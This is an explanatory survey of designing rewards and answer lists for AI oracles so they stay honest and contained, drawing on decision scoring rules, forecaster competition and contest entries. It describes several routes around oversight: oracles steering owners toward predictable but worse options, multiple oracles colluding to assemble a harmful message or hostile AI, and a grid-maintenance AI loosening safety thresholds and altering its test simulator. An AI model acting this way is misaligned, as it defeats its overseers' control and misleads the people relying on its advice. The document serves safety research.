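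Work not yet done needs more protection. Another entrant in *Contest* described a scheme in which the oracle ranks a million possible experiments by how much practical knowledge each would produce. The ranking goes to a computer program instead of to people. The program picks three experiments at random, keeps the oracle's order for those three and a shuffled list of the oracle's overall top ten, and deletes everything else. People carry out the three experiments, and independent experts rank the results. The program reveals what it kept only after the experts have finished. The oracle earns its reward if its order for the three matches the experts'.

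Under this scheme the experimenters can't work harder on the oracle's favourite, because they don't know which it is. The entrant contrasted it with a simpler plan, in which the oracle names ten experiments and people compare one of them with one it didn't name. Experimenters might then guess which was the oracle's, and the oracle would take this into account when choosing. The longer scheme also stops the top ten from influencing the score, provided the oracle receives its reward as soon as the experts have finished. People could even run the three experiments before switching the oracle on, which would help if it doubted that they would run them afterwards, but they would then have to keep the results from it.

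However, the test rarely checks the oracle's top recommendations. With three random draws from a million experiments, the chance of testing any of the top ten is about 1 in 33,000. Moving a worthless experiment into the top ten would lose the oracle at most three millionths of a reward on average, because that experiment has only a three-in-a-million chance of being drawn. A perfect maximiser would still avoid that loss, but a trained system could easily fail to avoid one so small. People would receive ten recommendations with almost no evidence from that episode that any of them was good.

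For two research projects, a simpler blind is to have a program pass on both names without revealing which is the oracle's choice. The owner finds out only after the judging and can then continue the better project. Si and colleagues used a similar blind, in which neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether an idea came from a human or an AI. They also checked whether the two groups of ideas were treated equally. Reviewers gave the code from both groups an average of 3.58 out of 5 and rated the two groups almost equally faithful to the original ideas. But researchers spent longer on the human ideas, 113 hours compared with 94, so an owner who copies this design should also record the hours.

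### Keeping the answer out of its own score

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) offers a way to measure how much an adviser's report still influences the evidence used to pay that adviser. The advisers may be human or AI, and they are paid for reports that somebody then acts on. A report should affect the decision but not the evidence used to pay its author, a separation Della Penna calls settlement factorization. The buyer keeps a fixed record of every report and may use all of them to decide. For each adviser, the buyer then obtains a verdict through a process that takes no further account of that adviser's report once the decision is settled. Any written explanation has to follow from the settled decision and its supporting evidence, and can't change the payment.

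For an oracle with a random comparator, the oracle's answer should determine which project gets the money. But once two projects are running, how they are judged should not depend on which one the oracle named.

Leakage, written ε, measures how far the actual judges depart from this. It is the largest difference between their probability of giving a particular verdict and an independent reference panel's probability of giving the same verdict, with the decision and the other evidence held fixed. If the reference panel would prefer a project 60% of the time and the actual judges prefer it 68% of the time, leakage is at least 0.08.

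Let S be the largest difference that the verdict can make to the payment, which is 1 when a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0. Suppose honest advice earns at least m more than any alternative under the reference panel. Della Penna proves that under the actual judges its advantage is at least

m − 2Sε

Suppose a solid project would win 70% of its comparisons before the reference panel and a showy one 55%, so m is 0.15. With leakage of 0.05, the solid project keeps an advantage of at least 0.15 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.05. The bound doubles the leakage because leakage can lower the better choice's score and raise the worse one's at the same time. With leakage of 0.10, the judges might give the solid project 60% and the showy one 65%, and the oracle would then name the showy one.

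This can happen even if the judges never see the report. In one of Della Penna's examples, an adviser earns 1 for correctly predicting a yes-or-no verdict. The reference process says yes half the time, so neither prediction has an advantage. If the actual judge says yes 60% of the time, whatever the adviser writes, then leakage is 0.10, and "yes" earns 0.60 on average while "no" earns 0.40. The difference of 0.20 is exactly 2Sε, so no tighter bound is possible. Similarly, hiding the oracle's choice won't help if the judges favour fashionable subjects, because the oracle can name a fashionable project.

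Higher stakes can overcome an adviser's outside interests, such as a supplier's wish to win a contract, but not a captured judge. If D is the most that the adviser could gain outside the payment by misleading the buyer, and the buyer multiplies all payments by c, honest advice is sure to pay best when

c × (m − 2Sε) > D

With m at 0.15, leakage at 0.05 and D at 0.20, multiplying the reward by more than four is enough. With leakage at 0.10, the bracket is −0.05, and no multiplier can make the left side positive. A larger multiplier increases the reward for honesty and the reward for pleasing the judge in the same proportion. In the example with the biased judge, multiplying the reward by 100 raises the gain from pandering from 0.20 to 20. An oracle that cares only about its reward has no outside interest to overcome, so a larger multiplier wouldn't change its choice.

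The owner can reduce leakage from ε to (1 − p)ε by having the reference panel decide a random share p of episodes. In the example with the solid and showy projects, leakage of 0.10 has to fall below 0.075, so the panel must decide more than a quarter of the episodes. The owner has to commit to p beforehand and select the episodes at random, independently of the answer. Otherwise the oracle could favour options that the panel is unlikely to see.

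To estimate leakage, an owner could show the same two finished projects to many panels and change only which one they believe the oracle chose. Suppose a project wins 62% of the time when the panels think the oracle chose it and 50% when they think it chose the other. Any independent panel's figure must be at least 6 percentage points away from one of these, so leakage is at least 0.06. Such tests can detect leakage but can't prove that it is small, and they miss any bias that all the panels share. For a quality like insight, a shared bias may be the larger problem. The owner then needs a reference that depends less on impressions, such as whether another laboratory can repeat the result before the episode ends.

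## Which reward makes the oracle pick what the designer wants?

Economists have studied a similar problem with human advisers. A firm asks an expert which of several projects to pursue, follows the advice and later sees how that project turns out. The expert knows more about the projects than the firm, so the firm can't check the advice and has to rely on the payment to keep the expert honest. An oracle that picks from a list is in much the same position as the expert, with a reward instead of a fee.

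### Paying in proportion to the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) work out which payments make it worthwhile for an expert to recommend the best project to a firm. They assume that the firm fixes the payment rule beforehand and always follows the recommendation. The payment may depend on what the expert says and on how the chosen project turns out, but not on what any other project would have produced. The expert cares only about getting the highest average payment.

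Under these conditions, the firm can simply give the expert a fixed share of the result. With a 1% share, a project with an expected value of £10 million earns the expert £100,000 on average, and one with an expected value of £8 million earns £80,000. The expert therefore recommends the first. For an oracle, the equivalent is

R(o) = c × (value of the outcome) + d

where c is any positive number and d is any fixed number. Neither changes which option has the highest expected reward.

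Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that, apart from some extreme cases, every reward rule that works must be a straight line of this kind. To see why, suppose an oracle must choose among three projects. The safe project always makes £4 million. The gamble is equally likely to make £10 million or nothing. The long shot has a 10% chance of making £30 million and otherwise makes nothing. The table gives each project's expected reward, with results in millions of pounds.

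| Reward | Safe project | Gamble | Long shot | Oracle's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result itself | 4 | 5 | 3 | Gamble |
| Square root of the result | 2 | 1.58 | 0.55 | Safe project |
| Square of the result | 16 | 50 | 90 | Long shot |
| The result, but never more than 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | Safe project |

An owner who wants the most money on average should want the gamble, and only the first reward selects it. A reward can make the oracle pick the wrong option wherever the graph of reward against value bends. If the reward for a middling result lies above the straight line between a good result and a bad one, the oracle prefers the certain middling result to some gambles worth slightly more. If it lies below the line, the oracle prefers some gambles worth slightly less than the certain result. Setting a maximum reward is a sensible precaution, but it also bends the graph.

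"Value" here means what the outcome is worth to the owner, which may not be proportional to money. An owner who needs £4 million to stay in business might value £10 million only slightly more than £4 million and regard making nothing as a disaster. A reward proportional to those values would make the oracle choose the safe project, as the owner wants. So before choosing the reward, the owner has to decide how much each result is worth, taking their attitude to risk into account.

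Some owners don't judge options by their average value. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that a payment can still get an expert to name the option the owner prefers, for a broad class of preferences. The class excludes preferring a coin toss between two outcomes to getting either one for certain. An employer might have this preference if they think tossing a coin between two equally good applicants is fairer than choosing one.

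### How the rank reward compares

The rank reward also uses the outcomes of options that the oracle didn't choose, so Oesterheld and Conitzer's result does not apply to it directly. But if the rivals' results are fixed, the reward depends only on the chosen option's own result. It jumps when the option overtakes a rival and stays the same in between. This is why a rank reward can favour a share that usually wins narrowly and occasionally becomes worthless. The reward is certain to give the right answer only if the owner values every place in the ranking equally.

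The designer can avoid the staircase by rewarding the oracle for the chosen option's lead over the average of its rivals. If the answer doesn't affect any result, the option with the highest expected value also has the highest expected lead, as it does when the lead is over one random rival.

If the answer does affect the rivals, the oracle gains when they do badly. In a related result about firms that consult several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that no expert should be able to sell shares in the firm's project short (bet that their value will fall), because that expert would profit from bad advice. A reward for the lead or for rank amounts to a short sale of every rival.

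A reward proportional to the chosen option's value does not have this flaw. If publicity raises the price of the share the oracle names, and the owner sells at that price, both the owner and the oracle gain. The oracle still has a motive to influence events, but only in ways that raise the value the owner records.

Sometimes the owner can reward good advice without following it. Della Penna describes a score that applies when an outside event determines what each option would have been worth. For example, a farmer who asks whether to harvest today or tomorrow can work out from the rainfall what each choice would have earned, and reward the oracle according to the value of the one it named.

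### Asking how good the best option is

The owner may also want to know what to expect from the recommended option. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the expert will reveal its expected value if the firm sells shares in the project at a rising price. In a simple version, the expert reports an expected value m, the project turns out to be worth y, and the payment is

m × y − m²/2

This is the same as buying m shares when the price of each additional share equals the number already bought. The expert keeps buying until the price reaches a share's value.

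Suppose the best project has an expected value of 6. Reporting 6 earns 36 − 18 = 18 on average. Reporting 5 earns 30 − 12.5 = 17.5, and reporting 7 earns 42 − 24.5 = 17.5. The expert still has a reason to recommend the best project, because a project with an expected value of 4 would earn at most 8.

The firm can't get any further details about the outcome this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any rule that strictly rewards the truth about, say, how much the result might vary will sometimes give the expert a reason to recommend a worse project. In their example, the best project leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while a bad project always leads to the same poor outcome. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the firm pays for an accurate forecast with a quadratic score. An honest forecast then earns 0.25 on average for the best project and 1 for the bad one, so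 the expert recommends the bad project, whose outcome is easy to predict.

The proof also shows that a firm with several experts can't pay each one according to how far their evidence changes the firm's mind, as a prediction market does, unless it knows in advance what sort of information each expert could have. Under a rule that rewards every honest recommendation, the firm has to pay something even to an expert whose evidence turns out to be useless. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's share beforehand, based on how much their information is likely to be worth.

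### Why not ask for probabilities and choose oneself?

An owner who can't assign numerical values to the outcomes might prefer that the oracle forecast the probability of each outcome under each option. The owner would then use the forecasts to choose. Robin Hanson's 1999 proposal for decision markets works like this, with a separate market for each action. Once someone has chosen an action, the bets on the others are void.

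Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found the flaw in 2010. Hudson retells their example, in which option A has a 50% chance of success and option B a 25% chance. The owner chooses the option with the higher forecast and rewards the forecaster with the log score. This score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain and right gets 0, and anyone else gets a negative score.

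If the forecaster is honest, the owner chooses A:

0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5 ≈ −0.69

If the forecaster says that A has only a 20% chance and tells the truth about B, the owner chooses B:

0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 ≈ −0.56

The oracle earns more by lying because B usually fails, which makes its outcome more predictable. Nobody tries A, so the lie goes undiscovered.

Changing the score doesn't help if the new one is also symmetric, treating success and failure alike. Every symmetric, strictly proper score gives an honest forecaster the lowest average reward when the chance of success is 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict, so B would earn more than A under all of them. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the owner always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric score can reliably get a single forecaster to tell the truth about the best option. A score that isn't symmetric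 can reward success more than failure, but the designer then has to say which outcomes are better, as with a proportional reward.

The forecaster's interests don't always conflict with the owner's. If A had a 90% chance of success and B a 60% chance, A would be both better and more predictable, and the forecaster would earn −0.33 by being honest and −0.67 by steering the owner to B. The danger is greatest when success is unlikely, as it often is in ambitious research. A project with a 1% chance of success would earn the forecaster about −0.06. The forecaster would only have to report that every other project's chance was below 1% to get the owner to choose it.

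A market with many traders has the same problem. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher market forecast of making a profit. The market currently puts the chance of profit at two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. The market pays traders for improving its forecasts, using a quadratic score. If the trader is honest, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the forecast for wind was already right. But if the trader corrects the forecast for solar and claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the trader earns an average of 2/9 for the correction.

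*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) traces such conflicts to the person who asks. That person creates both incentives by rewarding the expert for accuracy and using the expert's report to decide what to approve. The approval rule that serves the asker best removes the expert's reason to be honest.

### Choosing partly at random

Chen and colleagues make honesty pay by having the owner choose at random, with some chance of taking every option. The forecaster's score for the chosen option is then divided by the probability of choosing it. If the owner takes A with probability r and B with probability 1 − r, the expected reward is

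r × (score for A / r) + (1 − r) × (score for B / (1 − r)) = score for A + score for B

The probabilities cancel out, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. In Othman and Sandholm's example, claiming A has a 20% chance lowers the expected score for A from −0.69 to −0.92 and leaves the score for B unchanged.

Chen and colleagues compare the owner to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If students know which questions are more likely to be marked, they will spend more time on those. They have no reason to favor those questions if every question might be marked and marks on the less likely ones count for proportionately more.

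Every option needs some chance of being tried, because otherwise the reward can't ensure that a forecaster's honest report is the best one. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that the owner will never try, any given report has the same expected score for both. The same report must therefore be best for both, but it can't be honest for both, since their beliefs differ.

This honesty requires the owner to sometimes take an option that looks worse. In the example, taking B 5% of the time lowers the overall chance of success by only 1.25 percentage points. But if one of the options would be a catastrophe, the owner must sometimes take that too. Hudson doubts that people could commit to this or would know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

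Long lists also make the scores extremely uneven. Suppose an owner takes the best of 1,000 options 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other 999. Each of those has a 1 in 99,900 chance of being taken, so its score has to be multiplied by 99,900. An oracle that learns from such scores would need an enormous number of trials. This matters in practice because *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same scaled scores to train agents.

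### Compensating a forecaster who has a stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a forecaster who cares which decision the forecast leads to. For example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall if it is likely, but the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and wants the mayor to book it. Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, under which the forecaster's payment and private gain add up to a proper score.

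Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast is 40% or higher, and a booking is worth 0.10 to the forecaster. The mayor deducts the square of the forecast's error from the forecaster's pay. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%, reporting 40% lowers the forecaster's pay by only 0.01 on average and gains the 0.10 from the booking. But if the mayor pays the forecaster 0.10 whenever the ceremony is in the park instead, the forecaster gets 0.10 either way and does best by reporting 30%.

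The mayor has to know how much the booking is worth to the forecaster. If it is really worth 0.15, a gain of 0.05 remains, and the forecaster will exaggerate whenever the honest figure falls short of the threshold by less than about 22 percentage points. Making the penalty for errors ten times larger reduces that margin to about 7 points. Boutilier proves general limits of this kind that depend on how uncertain the decision maker is about the expert's interests and how steeply the score drops as errors grow.

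Compensation doesn't solve Othman and Sandholm's problem. The mayor's decision doesn't affect the weather, so the forecaster can't make the event easier to predict by changing the decision. Compensation also seems a poor remedy for an oracle that has picked up an unintended goal in training, since the owner would have to know what the goal was and how strongly the oracle pursued it.

### Making forecasters compete

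Hudson's way round the impossibility result needs at least two forecasters. Each one's score is

own score − average score of the other forecasters

The forecasters' scores always add up to zero. If the owner takes a more predictable option, everyone's forecasts improve together and the gain cancels out. Making the world less predictable doesn't raise a forecaster's score either, because everyone's forecasts get worse equally.

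The owner also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the owner believes the most favourable forecast for each option and then takes the option that looks best. In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose both forecasters claim that A has a 20% chance, so the owner takes B and both forecasters score 0. Either could do better by truthfully forecasting 50%. The owner would then believe that forecast and take A, and the honest forecaster would score −0.69 − (−0.92), or about 0.22.

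Exaggerating B fails for a similar reason. If both forecasters say that B has a 60% chance, the owner takes B. One of them can switch to the true figure of 25% without changing the decision, because the owner still believes the other's 60%. The honest forecaster earns about 0.25, at the other's expense.

The proof generalises these two cases using the idea of an equilibrium, a set of forecasts that no forecaster could gain by changing alone. With two forecasters, either can guarantee a score of 0 by copying the other, and since the scores add up to zero, both must expect 0 in equilibrium. Hudson proves that forecasters in larger groups must also expect 0. In equilibrium, no forecast can make an option look better than the best option really is, because someone could then earn more than 0 by telling the truth about the chosen option without changing the decision. Similarly, no one can understate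 the best option, because another forecaster could report it honestly, get the owner to take it and earn more than 0. The forecasters must therefore be honest about the best option, and the owner always takes it.

The forecasters have no strict incentive to be honest about the options that the owner rejects, though they don't gain by lying about them. To get reliable forecasts for some of these options, the owner can choose at random among the acceptable ones. Chen and colleagues' method requires the owner to give every option some chance of being taken, but with competing forecasters the owner can leave out the catastrophic ones.

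The owner can search a long list with few comparisons by splitting it in half, asking for forecasts of what would happen if the search continued in each half, and keeping the better half. Repeating this takes ten rounds for 1,000 options. Hudson also describes a shortcut in which another forecaster predicts which option the owner will choose, so the owner only has to compare that option with the rest as a group.

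### Testing the competition

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another, random network determined how likely each outcome was after each action. A simulated decision maker with random preferences favoured the actions that looked best, but chose partly at random. Training took account of how a forecast affected the decision, so a network could learn to steer the decision maker.

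A network trained only for accuracy became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, because it had learned to misdescribe actions whose outcomes were hard to predict. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about that time. When Hudson trained networks to compete, both kinds of accuracy improved and the decision maker's results kept improving.

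In a second experiment, Hudson tried to retrain networks that had already learned to steer. One method removed the effect of forecasts on decisions from the training signal. Another made the network compete with an identical copy of itself, with almost the same result. A third randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts, which competed. The third method removed the steering faster and more completely than the others, and led to better results for the decision maker. The findings held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the way of combining forecasts and the number of forecasters. The experiments support the theory, but they used a world with eight actions, so they give little evidence of how a far more capable system would behave.

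The theory assumes that all forecasters have the same beliefs. Hudson's post *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* explains that a forecaster who knows nothing cannot keep an informed one honest. Suppose an ignorant forecaster gives both A and B a 50% chance, and the owner averages the forecasts. If the informed forecaster honestly gives A 50% and B 25%, the averages are 50% and 37.5%, so the owner takes A and both forecasters score 0. If the informed forecaster instead gives A 20%, A's average falls to 35% and the owner takes B. The informed forecaster then scores −0.56 − (−0.69), or about 0.13, so it again gains by steering the owner's choice.

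If the forecasters were copies of one model, they would have the same beliefs. But each copy would have to treat the others' forecasts as beyond its control, and *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to ensure this. A copy that expects the others to reason exactly as it does may not expect to gain by being the only honest one. Hudson spent a significant part of the project looking for a rule that would work when forecasters have private information, and came to doubt that one exists.

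Competition removes only the motive to steer for a better score. In the comments on the post, a reader imagined a forecaster bribing the favourite to drop out of an election and then betting on someone else. Hudson agreed that a forecaster who could act in the world would have this motive, but relied on the fact that by default a predictive model can only make predictions.

### Numbers for outcomes or trust in forecasts

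A proportional reward needs only one oracle and one choice from the list, but the owner has to express the value of the result as a number, which Hudson sees as a serious weakness. If the owner could write down a full account of their values in advance, much of the problem of aligning AI would already be solved. If the owner decides the value afterwards, the oracle has a reason to influence that judgement, for example by bribery or threats.

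The objection is weaker for an oracle that picks from a list. The owner only needs a fair valuation of the outcome that happens, not a formula that covers every possible outcome. For a share, the sale price may be enough. The oracle also can't write a bribe or a threat, though it could still pick an option that would make the owner easier to please. For example, a research team that sends cheerful progress reports might get a higher valuation than one that does better work.

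If the owner asks for probabilities, they don't have to value outcomes in numbers, but they still have to judge them by comparing whole sets of probabilities. According to a comment below *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, this becomes difficult with ten or more possible outcomes, and sometimes with fewer. The forecasts also cover only the outcomes that somebody listed. If the only outcomes are "the project succeeds" and "the project fails", an honest forecast won't reveal that success would have a terrible side effect. With a proportional reward, the owner can take the side effect into account if it appears before the episode ends.

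A proportional reward therefore seems the better starting point for choosing between two shares, or among research projects whose results judges can score. Forecasts are more attractive when a mistake would be irreversible and the owner wants to see the risks before acting. But they also let the oracle convey much more information. An oracle that picks one of two options has two possible answers, while one that gives each option a whole-number percentage chance of success has 10,201 (101 × 101).

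## How much protection does a short list give?

An oracle that reports two percentages can give 10,201 different answers, but having that many is dangerous only if one of them would do harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two ways to keep harmful answers off the list.

One way is for people to read every entry before the oracle runs and keep only those they know or strongly suspect to be safe. This works for thirty criticisms of a plan, but nobody can carefully read a million project proposals.

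The other way is to limit the length of messages. The owner can allow every message shorter than the shortest harmful one without reading any of them. For example, if no message of fewer than six binary digits could do harm, the oracle could choose freely among 63 messages, counting the empty one. It could give answers that nobody had thought of in advance.

Nobody knows K. An entrant in *Contest* suggested asking the oracle how many bits of information it would need to do significant harm if it were malevolent. But the entry doesn't include a way to score the answer, and an oracle that wanted to send longer messages would have reason to name a high number.

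K also depends on what people will do with the message. A persuasive text probably needs at least a few sentences, but "yes" is enough to cause harm if the question was whether to switch on a dangerous machine. Limiting the length protects people from the oracle's wording, but the owner still has to consider what each answer would lead people to do.

A long entry can be safe if people wrote it. If the oracle picks one of a thousand ten-page essays by human authors, it contributes only the choice. This isn't true of lists that an AI helped to write. One contest entrant wanted three counterfactual oracles to draft international agreements and a low-bandwidth oracle to choose the best. That list would have only three entries, but each would be a long text written by an AI.

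### Counting bits

An oracle that picks one entry from a list L conveys at most log₂ |L| bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The oracle conveys less if people could have guessed the answer. For example, an oracle that says "yes" nine times out of ten conveys about 0.47 bits per answer on average.

| What the oracle chooses | Number of options | Bits, at most |
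|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of a thousand companies | 1,000 | 10 |
| One of a million projects | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| A place to search in "Pre-Crime 2" | About 1.5 billion | 30 |
| Any 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10 to the power of 400 | 1,329 |

Doubling the length of the list lets the oracle convey only one more bit. An oracle that chooses one of a million projects can convey about as much information as one that chooses four letters of the alphabet.

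Letting the oracle combine options adds bits much faster. In Wei Dai's "Evacuation!", the oracle can name any set of neighbourhoods, so a city with 100 of them gives it 100 bits. In James Miller's recipe for a new material, the oracle has about 87 bits if it picks seven substances from a list of 1,000 and gives them whole-number percentages that add up to 100. In the scheme for ranking a million experiments, the shuffled top ten alone can carry about 177 bits, or 38 letters.

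The number of bits also indicates how rare an entry the oracle can pick. Suppose one in a million possible entries is harmful. A random list of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of containing a harmful entry, while a random list of a million has a 63% chance. If the longer list does contain one, someone choosing at random would almost certainly miss it, but an oracle that stood to gain from it would find it.

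For lists too long to check, a contest entrant proposed limiting how much more likely the oracle can make any answer than it would be in a random draw. For example, the oracle could select 100,000 projects out of a million, and people could draw one of those at random. If one of the million is harmful, the chance of drawing it is at most 1 in 100,000, even if the oracle included it on purpose. This gives the oracle only 3.3 bits, but it makes the advice much weaker, because the best project has no better chance than the other 99,999. Halving the number of projects the oracle may select makes its advice more useful and gives it one more bit.

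### A simulation with a cheating answer

In 2019 Armstrong simulated an oracle whose predictions affect what happens. At each step, a program predicted a number between −5 and 5, then was given a number that depended partly on its prediction. Its loss was the square of the difference between the two numbers. Armstrong made a tiny range around 2.5 stand for cheating, such as hacking the system or tricking a human. A prediction of 2.5 always came true, so its loss was 0.

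The low-bandwidth version could predict only the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spent 1,000 steps trying them in turn, and for the other 9,000 it repeated the one with the lowest average loss so far. Armstrong ran the program 1,000 times. It settled on −2 in 50.3% of the runs and on −3 in the other 49.7%.

Both predictions have an average loss of 1. If the prediction is −2, the outcome averages −2, with a standard deviation of 1. If the prediction is −3, the outcome is always −4, so the error is always 1.

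Armstrong then gave the program 101 options, from −5.0 to 5.0 in increments of 0.1. This time it found 2.5 and predicted nothing else for the last 9,000 steps.

| Prediction | Average outcome | Average loss | Among the 11 options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4 | 1 | Yes |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0.25 | No |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | Yes |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | No |

The short list was safe because 2.5 was not on it. The program followed the same rule in both cases, and it would have cheated with a list of two numbers if one of them had been 2.5. A short list is less likely to include a cheating answer by accident. If Armstrong had drawn 11 of the 101 options at random, 2.5 would have been among them about 11% of the time. But a short list can leave out good answers. This one omitted −2.5, which has the lowest loss of any honest prediction, so the program's loss was four times higher than it needed to be.

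Armstrong put the cheating answer into the simulation by hand, so the simulation can't show how common such answers are in the real world. It also makes learning by trial and error look safer than it would be. With 101 options, the program tried 2.5 about ten times before settling on it. If 2.5 had been a message that got a real oracle released, the first try would have released it.

### When safe answers combine

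Suppose an owner is sure that any 5-bit message is safe but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from a list L of 32 entries, so together they can produce any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, a set written L × L. Even if every entry in L is safe, a pair may not be, just as a two-digit code can open a door that neither digit opens alone.

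The oracles might produce a harmful pair to earn a higher reward. Suppose each expects 0.9 for an honest half, but one particular pair would get them both released and earn each of them 1. An oracle that sends half of the harmful message earns nothing unless the other oracle completes it.

If the second oracle sees the first one's answer, the first can safely begin the harmful message. The second will finish it because a reward of 1 is more than it could earn honestly. The first oracle can predict this, so it also expects 1 instead of 0.9. The two don't need to agree on this beforehand.

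If neither sees the other's answer, an oracle that expects the other to be honest does best by being honest too. However, *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* warns that this protection fails if the oracles are superrational, meaning that each expects similar oracles to reach the same decision as itself. Such an oracle compares a reward of 0.9 if all are honest with a reward of 1 if all send the harmful message, so it sends the harmful message. Many low-bandwidth oracles could cooperate like this to create a hostile AI, which would then give them all the highest reward. Whether they would depends on how they make decisions, their incentives and the precautions people take.

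A comment on that post describes a way for this to happen without any oracle trying to cause harm. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. If both sets of numbers contained the code of the same hostile AI and people ran it, the AI would manipulate prices and harvests to match the predictions. Each oracle's prediction would then be correct, since the other's answer would be enough to create the AI. This seems far-fetched, because something would have to lead both oracles to these numbers instead of ordinary forecasts. The commenter suggested having each oracle assume that any program that reasons as it does also gives no answer, but acknowledged that defining which programs count might be hard.

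Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to settle each reward before asking the next question. The owner checks the first oracle's half of the answer, rewards that oracle accordingly and shuts it down before starting the second. In the example, the first oracle now earns nothing by beginning the harmful message, because its half is wrong and its episode ends before the second oracle can help. Knowing the first half also leaves only 32 of the 1,024 possible pairs, so the owner can read them all before running the second oracle.

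For this to work, people must be able to check each part of the answer separately. "Plan Criticism" could be split this way. One oracle would pick one of 32 sections of the plan, and people would spend a month examining it to judge whether it was a good choice. A second oracle would then pick one of 32 possible objections to that section. The remedy wouldn't help someone choosing among 1,024 companies for this year's investments. They could sort the companies into 32 groups and ask which group contains the best one, but the first oracle's reward would not arrive until the year was over.

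Another contest entrant suggested running several oracles on the same mathematical problem and showing people the answer only if all the oracles agreed. The idea was that honest oracles would give the same answer while dishonest ones would lie in different ways. A commenter replied that dishonest oracles might also agree, because there might be only one most profitable lie.

### Entries that do harm when people act on them

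A list of two options can be disastrous if people carry out whichever one the oracle picks. The commenter who objected to asking an oracle whether to release another AI also warned, "Don't let it control you with a single bit."

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how a reasonable-looking reward can favour a dangerous action. In the paper's example, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI therefore loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. The grid has fewer outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

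Suppose the company's engineers instead wrote a list of twenty possible changes and asked an oracle to choose one. With the same reward, the oracle would probably pick "loosen the thresholds" if it were on the list. But the engineers would have had a chance to remove that option, and they would be unlikely to include "change the simulator" at all.

This is a considerable advantage. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually correct a reward once they have found a particular way for it to fail. The difficulty is that an AI free to act as it likes has too many ways to fail for anyone to list them all in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe reward for an extremely capable AI must contain at least

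D / p

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest probability with which the AI could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between the lowest performance the designer would accept and roughly what such an AI would achieve if it pursued an arbitrary goal. If these are 0.5 and 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward needs at least 4 million bits. For a list of twenty changes, the engineers could instead mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable, which takes 20 bits.

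The comparison is only rough. The basic theorem assumes that people can't infer how good one outcome is from how good another is, which is seldom true. A second version lets people treat similar outcomes as a group. The 20 bits are also only as reliable as the engineers' judgement. Someone who didn't understand the thresholds might think loosening them was a harmless way to prevent outages.

Some dangerous entries are easy to miss because they serve the stated purpose so well. One contest entrant suggested asking an oracle how best to protect it from accidental breakdowns. The entrant noted that the list must not include anything that would make the oracle too difficult to shut down, but many good ways of protecting a machine from accidents would have that effect.

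A cautious owner could ask what would happen if an enemy chose from the list. If even the worst entry would be tolerable, a single answer can't do much harm, whatever the oracle's goal. A list of criticisms would usually pass this test, because the worst result is some wasted time. "Evacuation!" would fail it, since an enemy could empty a city needlessly.

An AI limited in this way can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a reward with very little information about the designer's wishes can improve on harmless, uninformed behaviour if the AI does not pursue the reward too hard. Their model limits the AI by penalising it for departing from the harmless behaviour. A list limits the AI differently, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but the result supports the idea that a crude reward can do some good if the AI has little room to exploit it.

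### A hostile AI that does not exist yet

Even if every entry on the list is harmless, something other than the owner's judgement might determine which one earns the most reward. For example, cousin_it imagined in *Contest* a hostile AI that rewards an oracle for letting it survive.

Suppose a funder asks an oracle to choose among four research plans, and one of them would prevent a hostile AI from emerging during the episode. Judges would give this plan an average score of 0.8, the highest of the four. If the funder chooses another plan, the AI has a 90% chance of emerging, taking control of the scoring and giving the oracle a 1. The oracle recommends that other plan because its expected score is at least 0.9. The funder sees only a reasonable plan and cannot tell why the oracle chose it.

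cousin_it considered this a milder form of a problem with oracles that give long answers. A long answer could contain instructions for building the hostile AI, which would make it appear sooner. If several oracles had overlapping prediction periods, each could pass the instructions back to an earlier one. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* calls this the "bucket chain" flaw. An oracle that picks one of four plans conveys only 2 bits, which is far too little to describe an AI, though enough to steer people away from the plan that would stop one.

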